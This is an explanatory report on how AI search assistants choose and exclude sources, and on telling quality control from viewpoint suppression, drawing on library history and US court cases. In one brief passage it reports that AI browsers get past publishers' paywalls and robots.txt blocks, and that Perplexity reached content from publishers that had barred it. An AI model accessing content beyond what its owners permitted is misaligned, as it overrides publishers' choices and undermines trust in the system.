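# Deciding which sources an AI assistant may exclude from its searches

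## How an AI assistant finds sources, and where one can be left out

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can answer a question from what its language model learned in training. It can also work as a retrieval-augmented assistant, which searches the web, reads some of the matching pages and writes its answer from them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about 7% of news consumers worldwide, and 15% of those under 25, use chatbots for news every week.

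An AI assistant reads only a few of the pages that match a question, so whoever sets the selection rules influences what the answer can contain. Some rules keep out spam and fabrication, but others could keep out an opinion, and the two kinds can be hard for outsiders to tell apart.

A source may be a publisher, a website or a single document. A block usually applies to a whole website, while ranking applies to individual pages. Exclusion is a rule or instruction that stops the assistant from ever fetching, reading or using a source. Down-ranking only moves the source lower in the search results.

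Some selection is unavoidable. According to *Web search*, OpenAI's documentation for developers, a model can take in at most 128,000 tokens of web material at once (a token is a word or a piece of one). At 2,000 tokens a page, that is 64 pages, and a common question matches far more. Reading also takes time and costs money, so someone has to decide how to rank the pages and where to stop.

If a user asks whether rent control reduces the supply of housing, 1,000 pages might match the question. The search engine might return 50 of them, and the assistant might read 8 and cite 4. These numbers are invented, but citing 4 pages is realistic. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries and found that six AI search tools cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 links on a Google or Bing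 results page.

| Stage | Pages left | What can remove a source | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to search | – | The model answers from training alone | AI company, operator, user |
| Wording of the query | – | Words or a language that match other pages | AI company, user |
| Search index | 1,000 | A crawler block, a paywall, a removal order | Publisher, search provider, government |
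| Ranking and filtering | 50 | A low position, a blocklist | Search provider, AI company, operator |
| Reading | 8 | A cap on text, code that discards results | AI company, operator |
| Use and citation | 4 | The model relies on other pages or omits the link | AI company, operator, user |

### Whether to search, and with what words

Searching is slow and expensive, so an automatic step decides from the prompt whether the model needs to search. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the event, and ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Wired blamed the model's training data, which ended in September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, asked the same question two days after the attack and got a correct answer from the web. In the Columbia Journalism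 Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the centre argued that the model had probably not been retrained in two days, so the step that decides whether to search was more likely at fault. The first answer left out every news report of the raid, although nobody had blocked any of them. AI companies do not disclose how this step works.

Under the rules in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches for recent events or current prices and answers directly on established facts. Operators, the businesses and developers that build products on an AI company's model, can make it search more or less often through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. They can also cap the number of searches. A model that treated the economics of rent control as settled knowledge would never look for the newest study. How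 much accuracy is lost by not searching depends on the question. On multiple-choice questions about the day's news, Suzgun and colleagues measured 89–97% accuracy with search and 51–61% without.

If the model searches, it writes the query itself and often splits the question into several queries. A search for "rent control housing shortage" will find different pages from one for "rent control tenant stability". Zhang and colleagues found that 37% of the web domains in their data turned up only in AI tools and not in ordinary search engines, and they suspect that this splitting explains the difference.

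Language has a similar effect. The six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested got 79% of questions from BBC Hindi right, against 89–91% for the other five language services. The mix of topics accounted for less than half of this gap. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, though no one had set out to exclude the Hindi press. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, they used the 10–12% given in English maritime reports instead of the 7% in the BBC Hindi article.

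### Publishers, crawlers and licences

The query runs against an index, a stored record of pages that programs called crawlers have collected. Later stages of the search can't rank a page that is missing from the index. Many AI companies use another company's index. Zhang and colleagues link ChatGPT to Bing and Gemini to Google, while Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly uses no outside provider.

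Publishers can keep their sites out of an assistant's searches, usually with robots.txt, a text file that tells crawlers, by name, which parts of a site to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* lists separate crawler names for separate jobs, so a publisher can block GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, and still admit OAI-SearchBot, which brings sites into ChatGPT's search results. It puts adoption at about 13% of 668,523 websites sampled in September 2026. OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply to page visits that a user starts, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Publishers can also hide text behind a paywall, but AI browsers such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet can get past both paywalls and robots.txt, as CJR reported in October 2025.

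Publishers can use a robots.txt entry called Google-Extended to opt out of Google's Gemini chatbot. Until recently, however, they had no separate control for AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, and could opt out only by giving up visibility in Google Search. This was still the case in January 2026, according to *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026).

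In June 2026 the British competition regulator, the CMA, required Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their content in generative AI (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* counts anyone who puts content on the web as a publisher. Google responded by adding a switch to Search Console, its dashboard for website owners. According to The Next Web's *UK forces Google to let publishers opt out of AI search results*, the switch removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google's conversational search) but leaves it in the ordinary results, and Google may not lower the site's ranking for opting out.

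Southern (2026) pointed out in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that Google has begun to put its Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews, so a news site that opts out could lose its place in those carousels too. Some publishers wanted to see the click data that Google had to give them by 3 December before they tried the opt-out, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*.

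A site could also disappear from Gemini's answers by accident. From 2027, Google plans to honour a shared robots.txt signal against AI training. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes the company's plan to treat that signal as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site mentions Google-Extended specifically. But Google-Extended also controls whether Gemini may use a site in its answers, so a publisher who objected only to training might have its pages excluded from those too.

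Blocks and licences do not always work as the parties expect. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a February 2025 test by the Tow Center, which took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave excerpts to eight AI search tools. It asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers whose pages it should not have been able to reach. Copies were one way round a block. USA Today had barred ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a version of its article on Yahoo News.

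AI tools also failed to identify articles they had permission to access. None of the 20 publishers blocked Microsoft's Copilot, which shares a crawler with Bing, yet it declined more questions than it answered. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had a content deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts. The researchers ran each excerpt once per tool and could see only robots.txt, not the other methods publishers use to block crawlers, so the individual cases are weaker evidence than the general pattern.

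Later tests used ordinary news questions instead of excerpts, and the effect of publishers' choices is much clearer in those. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools in October and November 2025. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), the BBC, which blocks AI crawlers, appeared in none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers, in 36% of Perplexity's and in 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews.

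Each figure has its own explanation. In a statement to reporters, printed in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI said it respects the BBC's choice. The country's most popular news outlet was therefore missing from ChatGPT, its most popular assistant, for a reason unrelated to the BBC's reliability or opinions. Perplexity pointed to outside crawlers it had worked with, Tobitt reported. Publishers could refuse Gemini separately, but AI Overviews came bundled with Google Search.

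Suzgun and colleagues found the same split in February 2026, using 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC stories. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the older GPT-4o mini in none. They attribute these differences at least partly to how far each company complies with the BBC's restrictions. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, because other outlets carried the same facts. This is somewhat reassuring for routine news, but less so for a story that only one outlet has. Of all errors in the study, 71.5% came from finding nothing useful or from finding a related source with different details.

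The effect of licences is harder to determine. The Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, was a source for 58% of ChatGPT's answers in the IPPR test. But it was also the most common source on Gemini, at 53%, so the deal may not be the whole explanation. A publisher may also sue one AI company and license its articles to another, as the New York Times did according to CJR. Its articles can then appear in one assistant's answers but not another's. IPPR worries that small and local outlets, which seldom get deals, will be left out. The Tow Center reported "striking geographic inequities" in the October 2026 update of its list of deals.

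### Ranking, filters and the pages read

In the rent control example, the assistant reads the first 8 of 50 candidates. If a tenants' union study slips from rank 6 to rank 8, the assistant still reads it, but if it slips to rank 12, the assistant never opens it. For this answer, the effect is the same as if someone had blocked the union's website. The page ranked ninth moves up to eighth, so the assistant reads that page instead. If the original eight pages were evenly split for and against rent control, and the new page comes from a landlords' association that opposes it, the split becomes three for and five against, even though no rule names a source or a view.

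Blocking a source and ranking it low have different effects over many questions. A study that ranks 12th for one wording may rank fifth for another, so an assistant that runs several queries has several chances to find it, whereas no query will return pages from a blocked website.

The cut-off at 8 is a setting, too. OpenAI lets operators choose a low, medium or high amount of search text for the model, and for long research tasks they can lift the standard budget. With Anthropic's newer search tool, Claude writes a small program to filter the results, and only what the program keeps reaches the model's working text. This saves money, but it can also exclude a page based on a test that Claude made up for that one request.

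Operators can exclude sources outright. According to OpenAI's documentation, they can set an allowlist of up to 100 sites, which are the only ones the search may use, or a blocklist of up to 100 sites it must never use. The sample code, for a question about a diabetes drug, allows five medical and government sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The blocklist is redundant, since the allowlist already excludes every other site. An allowlist is more drastic than a blocklist because it also excludes any site its author forgot.

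Anthropic likewise accepts either an allowlist or a blocklist, but not both. Under an October 2025 version of its rules, developers' requests can narrow their organisation's list but never widen it. The filters can fail. A developer who tested OpenAI's blocklist 213 times found blocked sites among the consulted sources in 13 tests, according to the forum post *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*.

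The AI company can also exclude a source with a sentence in the system prompt, as xAI's instructions to Grok showed in 2025. Users have less control, but they can ask for a particular outlet, and some products let them choose preferred sources.

### A written answer instead of a list of links

An assistant can use a page to shape its answer without mentioning it. OpenAI gives developers a field listing every web address the model consulted, and notes that this list is often longer than the list of citations, which is what ordinary readers see. Citations can also be easy to miss. When the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI News Audit* asked four assistants about recent Canadian articles with web search on, they linked to Canadian news sites in 29–69% of responses but named the original outlet in the text in only 1–16%.

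A list of links is also a selection, and people rarely look far down it. Zhang and colleagues cite a click-through rate of about 0.63% for Google's second page, where the 12th result usually appears. But the reader of a list can see that sources are competing, compare ten headlines, notice that all of them come from one side, and go on to the next page. An answer built from four sources doesn't show that the other 46 candidates existed, and people who get a summary tend to stop searching, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

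Whether assistants narrow the range of outlets overall is less clear. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, asked three models for news on 24 topics over a week. GPT-4o mini returned nearly as many links as Google News (1,657 against 1,677) but from 127 domains instead of 291. Zhang and colleagues, who looked at all kinds of queries and not only news, found that AI tools spread their citations somewhat more evenly across sites than Google and Bing did. The findings are compatible: a tool can use many different sites over thousands of questions and still show few of them to any one reader. (Which way the citations lean politically is a separate measurement.)

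An assistant also differs from a results page in who makes the claims. Each headline on a results page belongs to its publisher, but an assistant merges its sources into its own statements and can present a gap in those sources as a fact about the world. When Wired asked Perplexity about Maduro's capture, Perplexity replied that the premise "is not supported by credible reporting or official records" and suggested that the user had encountered misinformation. A traditional search engine with stale results would have shown them with their dates.

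## Telling quality control from viewpoint suppression

A user who never sees a source can't tell whether someone excluded it for inventing quotations or for its politics. Excluding it for invented quotations is quality control, as long as the same defect would count equally against any other source. Excluding it for its politics, or by a criterion that stands in for its politics, is viewpoint suppression. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because a person who dislikes an opinion can usually find some fault in the page that expresses it. Librarians have argued about this since long before web search existed, because they turn down most of what publishers print and also promise not to censor.

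### Asheim's argument

In *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), the American librarian Lester Asheim asked whether librarians had any right to say that they select books while other people censor them. He quoted a 1928 book by two skeptics from outside the profession, Morris Ernst and William Seagle, who thought librarians used their limited funds as an excuse for buying only "wholesome" books.

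He set aside the books that the law bans, since a librarian has no decision to make about those. His main example was James Joyce's novel *Ulysses*, which American courts cleared for circulation in 1933. A reader might fail to get it because customs officers stopped it at the border, a local pressure group forced it off the shelves, or the librarian decided not to buy it. The effect on the reader is the same in every case, so it can't be what separates selection from censorship.

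The reach of a decision doesn't separate quality control from viewpoint suppression either. A librarian controls one library and a customs ban covers a whole country, but people call a Boston pressure group's bans censorship even though its reach is also limited. And in many towns the library is the only real source of books. If reach were the test, a small-town library that didn't buy an expensive scholarly work would be censoring, and a big-city library that rejected an unpopular political opinion would not. Asheim suspected that most librarians would judge those two cases the other way round.

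No library can buy or house everything, so rejecting a book doesn't by itself prove censorship. But Asheim thought it dishonest to stop there, because librarians would refuse some books even with unlimited money. They cite the author's sincerity, literary quality, the effect on readers and the customs of the community, and a censor can cite all of these too. People tend to find an opinion more sincere when they share it, and a book badly written when they dislike it. Nobody had solid evidence of how books affect readers, yet the usual argument for a ban is a guess about harm. Following community custom would have kept out many classics.

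Asheim reasoned that if selectors and censors appeal to the same standards, they must differ in how they apply them. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it and can nearly always find one, because almost every book has a flaw. The selector judges the content of the whole work, but the censor may condemn it for a few passages or for the author's nationality, religion, politics or marriage. The censor also trusts only his own judgment, while the selector trusts readers to make up their own minds.

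Asheim's distinction between the censor, who looks for reasons to reject a work, and the selector, who looks for reasons to keep it, applies partly to an AI assistant. Someone who combed a tenants' union's study of rent control for one careless sentence and then blocked the union's website would fit his description of the censor. But looking for reasons to keep a source is less helpful when the assistant can read only 8 of 50 pages, because most of the 50 will have some merit and every page it keeps pushes another one out. An operator could also suppress a view by drawing up an allowlist of ten research institutes that all oppose rent control, even with a good reason for including each of them.

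The larger difficulty is that Asheim's distinction depends on motive. He compared a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life with a sadist who amputates for pleasure. The patient loses a leg either way, but the acts are different. He conceded that people make their motives sound better than they are, so we have to check what they say against what they do.

Asheim also thought that a librarian who turns down a book for fear of complaints is censoring it, even if the librarian has nothing against the book. Readers may still argue that a book is wrong and try to convince others. His example of improper pressure was a police force that threatens to find fire hazards in a theatre because it dislikes the film. By the same reasoning, an AI company should consider a letter that shows an error in a source, but should not drop the source because an advertiser has threatened to leave.

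### Avoidance that passes for selection

A few years later the sociologist Marjorie Fiske studied how Californian librarians chose their books. The state had gone through years of political attacks on school textbooks and library collections, and the California Library Association's intellectual freedom committee wanted to know their effect. Between 1956 and 1958 Fiske's team carried out 204 interviews in 26 communities, with 156 librarians and 48 school administrators according to Latham's *Heat, Humility, and Hubris* (2014). The interviewers took notes by hand instead of recording the interviews, or wrote up the conversation from memory if the person objected to notes.

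In the Library with the Lead Pipe's *The Fiske Report* (2010) quotes findings that nearly half of those interviewed expressed unequivocal support for the freedom to read. But nearly two-thirds of the librarians with a say in selection recalled deciding against a book because it or its author was controversial, and nearly a fifth habitually avoided such material. Of the lending libraries, 82% restricted access to some items, for example by keeping them in the librarian's office or under the front desk, and nearly a third had permanently removed controversial items.

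The librarians said that books had to be in "good taste", "suitable" or "appropriate", and school librarians said that books had to supplement the curriculum. They didn't talk about censorship. They used "balance" just as loosely, some for weeding out old books and others for covering all sides of an issue. An outsider couldn't tell from any of these words whether a librarian was making an honest judgement or trying to stay out of trouble.

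Most of the caution seems to have come from the librarians themselves. Latham recounts that the sociologist Talcott Parsons, commenting on the findings in 1958, singled out the contrast between how much librarians restricted and how little the public pressed them to. A reviewer for Library Journal pointed to the more flattering finding that librarians usually resisted strongly when outsiders tried to censor a book. But a librarian who would have defended a book on the shelf might never have ordered it, and nobody would have noticed.

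Latham objects that the study never defines restrictive behaviour, and the underlying data have never been found. Another reviewer, David Sabsay, complained that it counted librarians as restrictive if they passed over *Peyton Place*, a racy novel that he thought had little merit. That confuses judging quality with avoiding controversy, which the study was meant to tell apart. The two-thirds figure is harder to dismiss because it counts decisions that the librarians themselves attributed to controversy.

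Later research suggests the same. A 1972 survey of public librarians in the American Midwest found that they readily endorsed intellectual freedom, but that many did not feel strong enough to act on it under pressure. The journal *In the Library with the Lead Pipe* reports that a 2002 study of Texas high schools found signs of self-censorship in over 80% of them. This research doesn't measure what AI companies do, but it does mean that when a company's staff describe a source as "low quality", the description alone is weak evidence, even if they believe it.

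### What the library codes permit

Library associations have tried to put this distinction in writing. The American Library Association (1939) adopted a Library Bill of Rights. Under its current text, libraries should offer all points of view on current and historical issues, and should not exclude material because of its creators' origin, background or views, or remove it because of "partisan or doctrinal disapproval".

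The American Library Association's *Evaluating Library Collections* (1973), last amended in 2019, gives more detailed guidance. It accepts accuracy, currency, cost, relevance, content, usage and community interest as reasons for adding or removing an item. Personal bias is not an acceptable reason, nor is the possibility that some people may find the item controversial or objectionable. If a book contains views that readers now consider offensive, the association prefers that libraries explain the context rather than remove the book.

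A librarian may discard a medical guide that gives the wrong doses, but not a book on abortion simply because it annoys people. Many real cases fall between these two. The criteria "content" and "community interest" are broad enough to justify almost any decision, including the ones that the librarians in Fiske's study described as a matter of suitability. The American Library Association also warns only that controversy should not be the *sole* reason for a removal, so a librarian with mixed motives can cite the acceptable one and leave out the other.

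The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) gives similar advice to libraries worldwide. Its Statement on Libraries and Intellectual Freedom (1999) asked libraries to select materials on professional grounds and not according to political, moral or religious views. Its Statement on Censorship (2019) lists quality, currency, format and cost as examples of professional grounds. The 2019 statement defines censorship broadly, covering private bodies as well as governments, and mentions algorithms that filter content. It says any restriction should be proportionate, transparent and no heavier than necessary, and warns that self-censorship may go unrecorded, which makes it harder to detect and oppose.

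The codes do not require equal space for every opinion. The American Library Association's *Diverse and Inclusive Collections*, amended in 2025, allows for differences in how much accurate and up-to-date material is available. A library with forty sound books on vaccination and hardly any sound ones against it doesn't have to balance the numbers. An uneven result may justify a closer look at a rule, but it doesn't prove the rule is biased.

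### Four tests that do not depend on motive

Asheim's contrasts and the codes can be turned into questions about the rule itself. Answering them requires access to the rule and some record of how the company has applied it, but not knowledge of what anyone privately thought. The examples below concern searches about rent control.

| Question | A rule that passes | A rule that fails |
|---|---|---|
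| Can someone state it without naming an opinion? | Exclude sites that invent quotations | Exclude sites that campaign for rent control |
| Would it remove an opposing source with the same record? | Three uncorrected errors exclude a tenants' union or a landlords' association | Three uncorrected errors exclude only the tenants' union |
| Did it exist before the case arose? | The company publishes a rule in March and applies it to a site in June | The company writes a rule to fit a site that drew complaints last week |
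| Does it look at the content, and not only at who wrote it? | Check a site's figures against the data it cites | Exclude anything from a trade union |

A company can fairly easily get round the requirement that a rule name no opinion. For example, it could exclude every page that contains the phrase "housing justice". The phrase names no opinion, but supporters of rent control probably use it far more often than opponents do. The requirement is still useful, because a person who has to put a rule into neutral words sometimes finds that they can't.

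A better way to catch proxies of this kind is to find a site on the opposing side with the same defect and check whether the company excluded it too. The sites compared should have similar records, but the rule need not remove equal numbers from each side. If a rule against fabricated quotations removes nine sites on one side and two on the other, that may only be because more sites on the first side fabricated quotations. When the opposing side has no good counterpart, the comparison has to use a source with the same defect on a different subject.

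The timing of a rule is weaker evidence. A company can't foresee every kind of abuse, so it will write some rules in good faith only after a case prompts them. It can then apply the new rule to every source it already uses, not just the one that drew attention. An old rule isn't necessarily a good one either, because a standard as vague as "suitable" can be in a policy for years before someone uses it to justify removing whatever they want.

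Judging content instead of authorship is hard in practice because nobody reads every page of a website before blocking it. OpenAI's sample blocklist excludes all of Wikipedia, whatever each page contains. But a publisher's track record differs from its identity. Asheim's examples of irrelevant facts included an author's race, religion and political affiliations. A history of made-up figures is also a fact about the publisher, but it helps predict whether the next figure is made up.

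A rule may need to be checked against all four tests. Suppose an AI company drops any site that attracts 500 complaints in a month. The rule mentions no opinion, is set in advance and applies the same threshold to every site. But like Asheim's frightened librarian, the company is responding to complaints rather than to what the site published, so the side that is better at organising complaints can get the other side's sources removed.

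### The ebooks that hoopla removed

In February 2022, American librarians found Holocaust-denial books on hoopla, a digital lending service for public libraries. GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, reported that more than 8,000 libraries in the United States and Canada used the service, and that *The Hoax of the Twentieth Century* was among the titles. Libraries often hadn't chosen these books and didn't know they were offering them. Hoopla supplied the collection and charged libraries a fee for each loan.

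On 22 February two campaign groups, the Library Freedom Project and Library Futures, published a joint protest about Holocaust denial and other fascist books on the library ebook platform Hoopla. The books included a sympathetic biography of Hitler and a new translation of a book by Richard Walther Darré, who had run the SS Race and Settlement Main Office. Hoopla took them down within 48 hours, according to Library Journal's *Holocaust Denial Materials and Other Fascist Content Removed from Library Ebook Platforms*.

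This can be read as quality control, because the Holocaust happened and a book that denies it is wrong about its central subject. Protesters quoted in Price (2022), *Library Freedom Project Calls on OverDrive, Hoopla to Deplatform Holocaust Denial Materials*, objected that hoopla offered such material "as nonfiction ebooks" without proper vetting. Hoopla's founder, Jeff Jankowski, told Library Journal that the company had to remove titles that were "not factual" from its collection. He said that some had arrived through an aggregator and that hoopla hadn't realised it was carrying them. If so, nobody had selected those books, and removing them was part of a selection process that should have happened earlier.

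Other parts of the record fit suppression under pressure. Hoopla removed the titles after a public protest, then revised its review policies. In his letter to customers, Jankowski justified the removals by the "hateful nature" of the titles, which is a judgement on what the books advocate. Alison Macrina, who directs the Library Freedom Project, told Library Journal that her view of free speech takes account of power and of who is at risk of being silenced. That is a serious position, but it makes the decision depend on which side a speaker is on, which a viewpoint-neutral rule can't do.

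OverDrive, a rival service, had offered the Darré translation to libraries, though none had bought it. Its chief executive, Steve Potash, said OverDrive would not have taken the book down. He believed the distributor had withdrawn it. He argued that people who study propaganda or the Holocaust have legitimate uses for such texts, and said he would resist similar pressure to remove books on gender identity or the racial history of the United States.

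Excluding Holocaust denial easily passes the first test. A rule against listing a book as nonfiction when overwhelming documentary evidence contradicts its central claim doesn't mention any opinion, and it would also remove a book that invented Nazi crimes. But the rule doesn't cover everything that hoopla withdrew. It wouldn't exclude Darré's book, which is a historical document, because a faithful translation accurately records what a leading Nazi wrote. An introduction explaining who Darré was would address most of the worry about readers coming across it unprepared. Whether the rule covers the Hitler biography would depend on the book's factual errors, because sympathy for Hitler, however repellent, is an opinion.

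Hoopla did less well on equal treatment. Vice reported that the company had removed "a handful of titles" from a collection that also contained many low-quality books promoting COVID disinformation and conversion therapy. The head of the Worcester Public Library told GBH about a 56-page book that blamed the pandemic on several people, including President Biden's son. If Hoopla removed titles because they were false, the same reason applied to that book. Removing only the titles in the headlines suggests that Hoopla chose which false books to remove based on publicity.

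Extending the rule to everything the critics disliked would have caused a different problem. The examples Macrina gave GBH included claims that COVID was a Chinese hoax and that it was a punishment from God. Evidence can refute the first claim, but the second is a religious belief that fact-checkers cannot test. A library can decline a book about divine punishment because it is badly argued, but not on the basis of a rule about factual accuracy.

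It is also unclear whether hoopla had a rule before the protest. Jankowski said the books had slipped past existing reviews by people and software, which suggests that some standard existed, but critics were still asking the company to explain how it selected titles. We also don't know how closely anyone read the books before removing them. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups, had identified two of the publishers as hate groups. That is a good reason to inspect their books, but removing them for that reason alone would fail the test of content.

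The evidence supports removing the Holocaust-denial titles from a popular nonfiction collection, but it doesn't support all of the removals on the same ground. Librarians disagreed. *Library Twitter's Push-Button Shushing Action* describes how the librarian Nancy Pearl was attacked on Twitter later that year for refusing to censor Holocaust-denial books. For one Ontario library the question was partly legal, because Canadian law prohibits hate propaganda. It cancelled its hoopla subscription when the company couldn't guarantee that such titles would not return.

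### Where an assistant differs from a library

The American Library Association's *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights* states that offering a book does not mean the library agrees with it. A library can therefore keep a Holocaust-denial book for researchers without presenting its claims as true. An assistant that works those claims into an answer may end up telling the user that the Holocaust didn't happen.

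A stricter standard of accuracy is justified for pages that support an assistant's factual claims, but it doesn't justify hiding a Holocaust denial book from every search. If a user asks when the Holocaust took place, the book adds nothing useful. If the user asks which arguments deniers make, or how they present themselves as historians, the book is direct evidence. Whether to exclude it depends on what the assistant would use it for, but a blocklist applies to every question.

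The library profession's distrust of ratings is also a poor guide for AI assistants. The American Library Association warns that labels and rating systems can conflict with intellectual freedom, because people have the right to form their own opinions about what they read. A library can put two contradictory books on the same shelf and let readers compare them. If an assistant finds a claim on one page that rents fell by 10% and a claim on another that they rose by 10%, it has to report the disagreement or decide which page to believe. To choose between the pages, it needs some judgement of their reliability.

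An assistant also works on a much larger scale. Asheim worried about the town where the library was the only source of books. Macrina described a newer version of the problem to Library Journal, in which selection moves from individual libraries to a few vendors and one decision affects every library that uses the service. An AI company's blocklist can affect all of the company's users at once. Those users can still look elsewhere, as library users can order a book from another library, but only if they suspect that something is missing.

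A library's catalogue helps people tell quality control from viewpoint suppression, because anyone can search it for a title and see whether the library has it. Hoopla's critics made their case this way, with screenshots of search results from before the removal. Web filters reduced some of this openness, even inside libraries. Pinnell-Stevens argued in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace* (2002) that a filter could not count as selection, partly because its makers kept the list of blocked sites secret, so librarians couldn't review what they were excluding.

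A retrieval-augmented assistant puts together a new set of pages for each question, so it has no fixed catalogue that an outsider could search. An outsider could ask hundreds of questions and notice that a site never appears, but would still not know whether the AI company had excluded it or the publisher had blocked access, as the BBC did with ChatGPT.

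## What the law allows libraries, companies and governments to exclude

Even if an outsider could prove that someone excluded a source because of its opinions, a court might not be able to intervene. In the United States, much depends on who made the decision. The First Amendment bars the government, including states, counties and towns, from abridging the freedom of speech. A county library is part of the government, so its readers can at least argue that the amendment limits what it removes. OpenAI and Google are private, so a publisher can't use the amendment against them, but the companies can use it to challenge laws that dictate what they show. A company's choice may count as the government's if officials pressed it to drop a source or to stop dropping one.

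### Public libraries

The Supreme Court's main case on removing library books is *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982). A school board in New York State had ordered nine books out of its school libraries, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, and students sued. Five of the nine justices let the case go towards a trial, for different reasons. Justice William Brennan, writing for three of them, thought students had a right to receive ideas. In his view, a board could remove a book because it was pervasively vulgar or educationally unsuitable, but not because the board disliked its ideas. Justice Byron White wanted the facts settled first and gave no view on the First Amendment.

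Lawyers still disagree about what *Pico* decided. In the opinion printed in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari Appendix*, the Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, counted a majority of justices against any right to have a library provide particular books. Prelogar, McDowell and colleagues (2025), who represented the readers in that case, counted eight justices in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* who accepted that the First Amendment limits removals meant to suppress a viewpoint. Even Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented, agreed that a Democratic school board couldn't remove every book that favoured Republicans. Both counts can be right, because officials may be forbidden to remove a book for partisan reasons even if readers have no right to demand it.

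The Fifth Circuit case, *Little v. Llano County*, began in a Texas county of about 21,000 people. In 2021 a few residents objected to seven humorous children's books with titles such as *I Broke My Butt!* Two of the residents kept borrowing the books so that nobody else could. That autumn a state legislator sent school districts a list of 850 books, most of them about race or sexuality. The residents looked for those titles in the county's libraries and complained of "pornographic filth" to the county judge, who heads the body that oversees the libraries. By the end of the year the libraries had removed 17 books. They included a history of the Ku Klux Klan, a transgender teenager's memoir, Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste* and Maurice Sendak's *In the Night Kitchen*, which has drawings of a naked toddler.

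The library director testified that she had made the final decisions under the usual rules for weeding a collection, which let librarians discard books that are misleading, worn out, superseded, trivial, irrelevant to the community or easy to borrow elsewhere. But according to the dissenting judges, she removed eight of the books within a week of receiving the residents' list and had read none of them. The head librarian testified that most of the removals broke the county's own weeding rules. Another librarian refused to take part in the removals, which she called censorship, and lost her job. The county then appointed several of the complainants to a new library board, which closed its meetings to the public.

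Seven library users sued in 2022. A district judge ordered the county to put all 17 books back, and a three-judge appeals panel reduced the number to eight. In May 2025 the full appeals court voted 10 to 7 to dismiss the free speech claims.

Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan, writing for the majority, argued that earlier cases had stopped the government from coming between a willing speaker and a listener, for instance by holding back communist literature in the post. None had required the government to supply the literature. He reasoned that if readers could sue over a book a library removed, they could also sue over one it never bought. He added that nobody had banned these 17 books, since anyone could buy them or borrow them elsewhere.

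Duncan also thought that no judge could reliably tell a permitted removal from a forbidden one. The panel had allowed libraries to remove books for inaccuracy, vulgarity or unsuitability but not for their ideas, and its two majority judges then disagreed about nine of the 17 books. He gave the example of a racist book by a former Klansman, where calling the book inaccurate is often the same as disliking its viewpoint. He quoted instructions in librarians' professional manuals to discard books with racial bias or outdated ideas about gender roles, and considered this viewpoint discrimination too. The readers' lawyers accepted that under their rule a library would have to keep the Klansman's book.

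This is a serious objection to any rule that depends on motive. It is weaker in a case like Llano County's, where the director removed many of the books without reading them and so could hardly have judged them inaccurate. Some cases will be too close for a court to decide, but not all.

Seven of the ten judges in the majority also concluded that a library's choice of books is government speech, which the First Amendment doesn't restrict. *Fifth Circuit*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that the other three thought the first argument was enough. The seven relied on a 2009 Supreme Court ruling that a city was expressing itself when it accepted some donated monuments for a park and refused others. In their view, a library that selects a book likewise tells the public that the book is worth reading.

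This argument would let a government library remove one side of any dispute, and voters could object only if they noticed. According to Prelogar and colleagues, the county's lawyer conceded that his position had no "limiting principle" and would allow a library to remove every book on the benefits of owning firearms, or on the dangers of communism.

Judge Stephen Higginson's dissent, which six colleagues joined, used strong language about book burners but argued for a narrow result. He would have kept the *Pico* test and let a trial establish why officials removed the books, rather than declaring the county guilty. He thought the test applied even more strongly to public libraries than to schools, because a government has no business shaping the beliefs of adults. He also distinguished between removing a book, which the First Amendment might forbid, and declining to buy one, which it would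 not. Judge James Ho rejected that distinction in a concurring opinion, arguing that nobody would let an agency refuse to hire people because of their race as long as it didn't fire them for it.

Ho's comparison is hard to answer in principle, but there is a practical reason to treat removals differently. A removal usually leaves evidence, such as an email or a gap in the catalogue. When a cautious librarian never orders a controversial book, as many in Marjorie Fiske's study admitted, a court may have nothing to examine.

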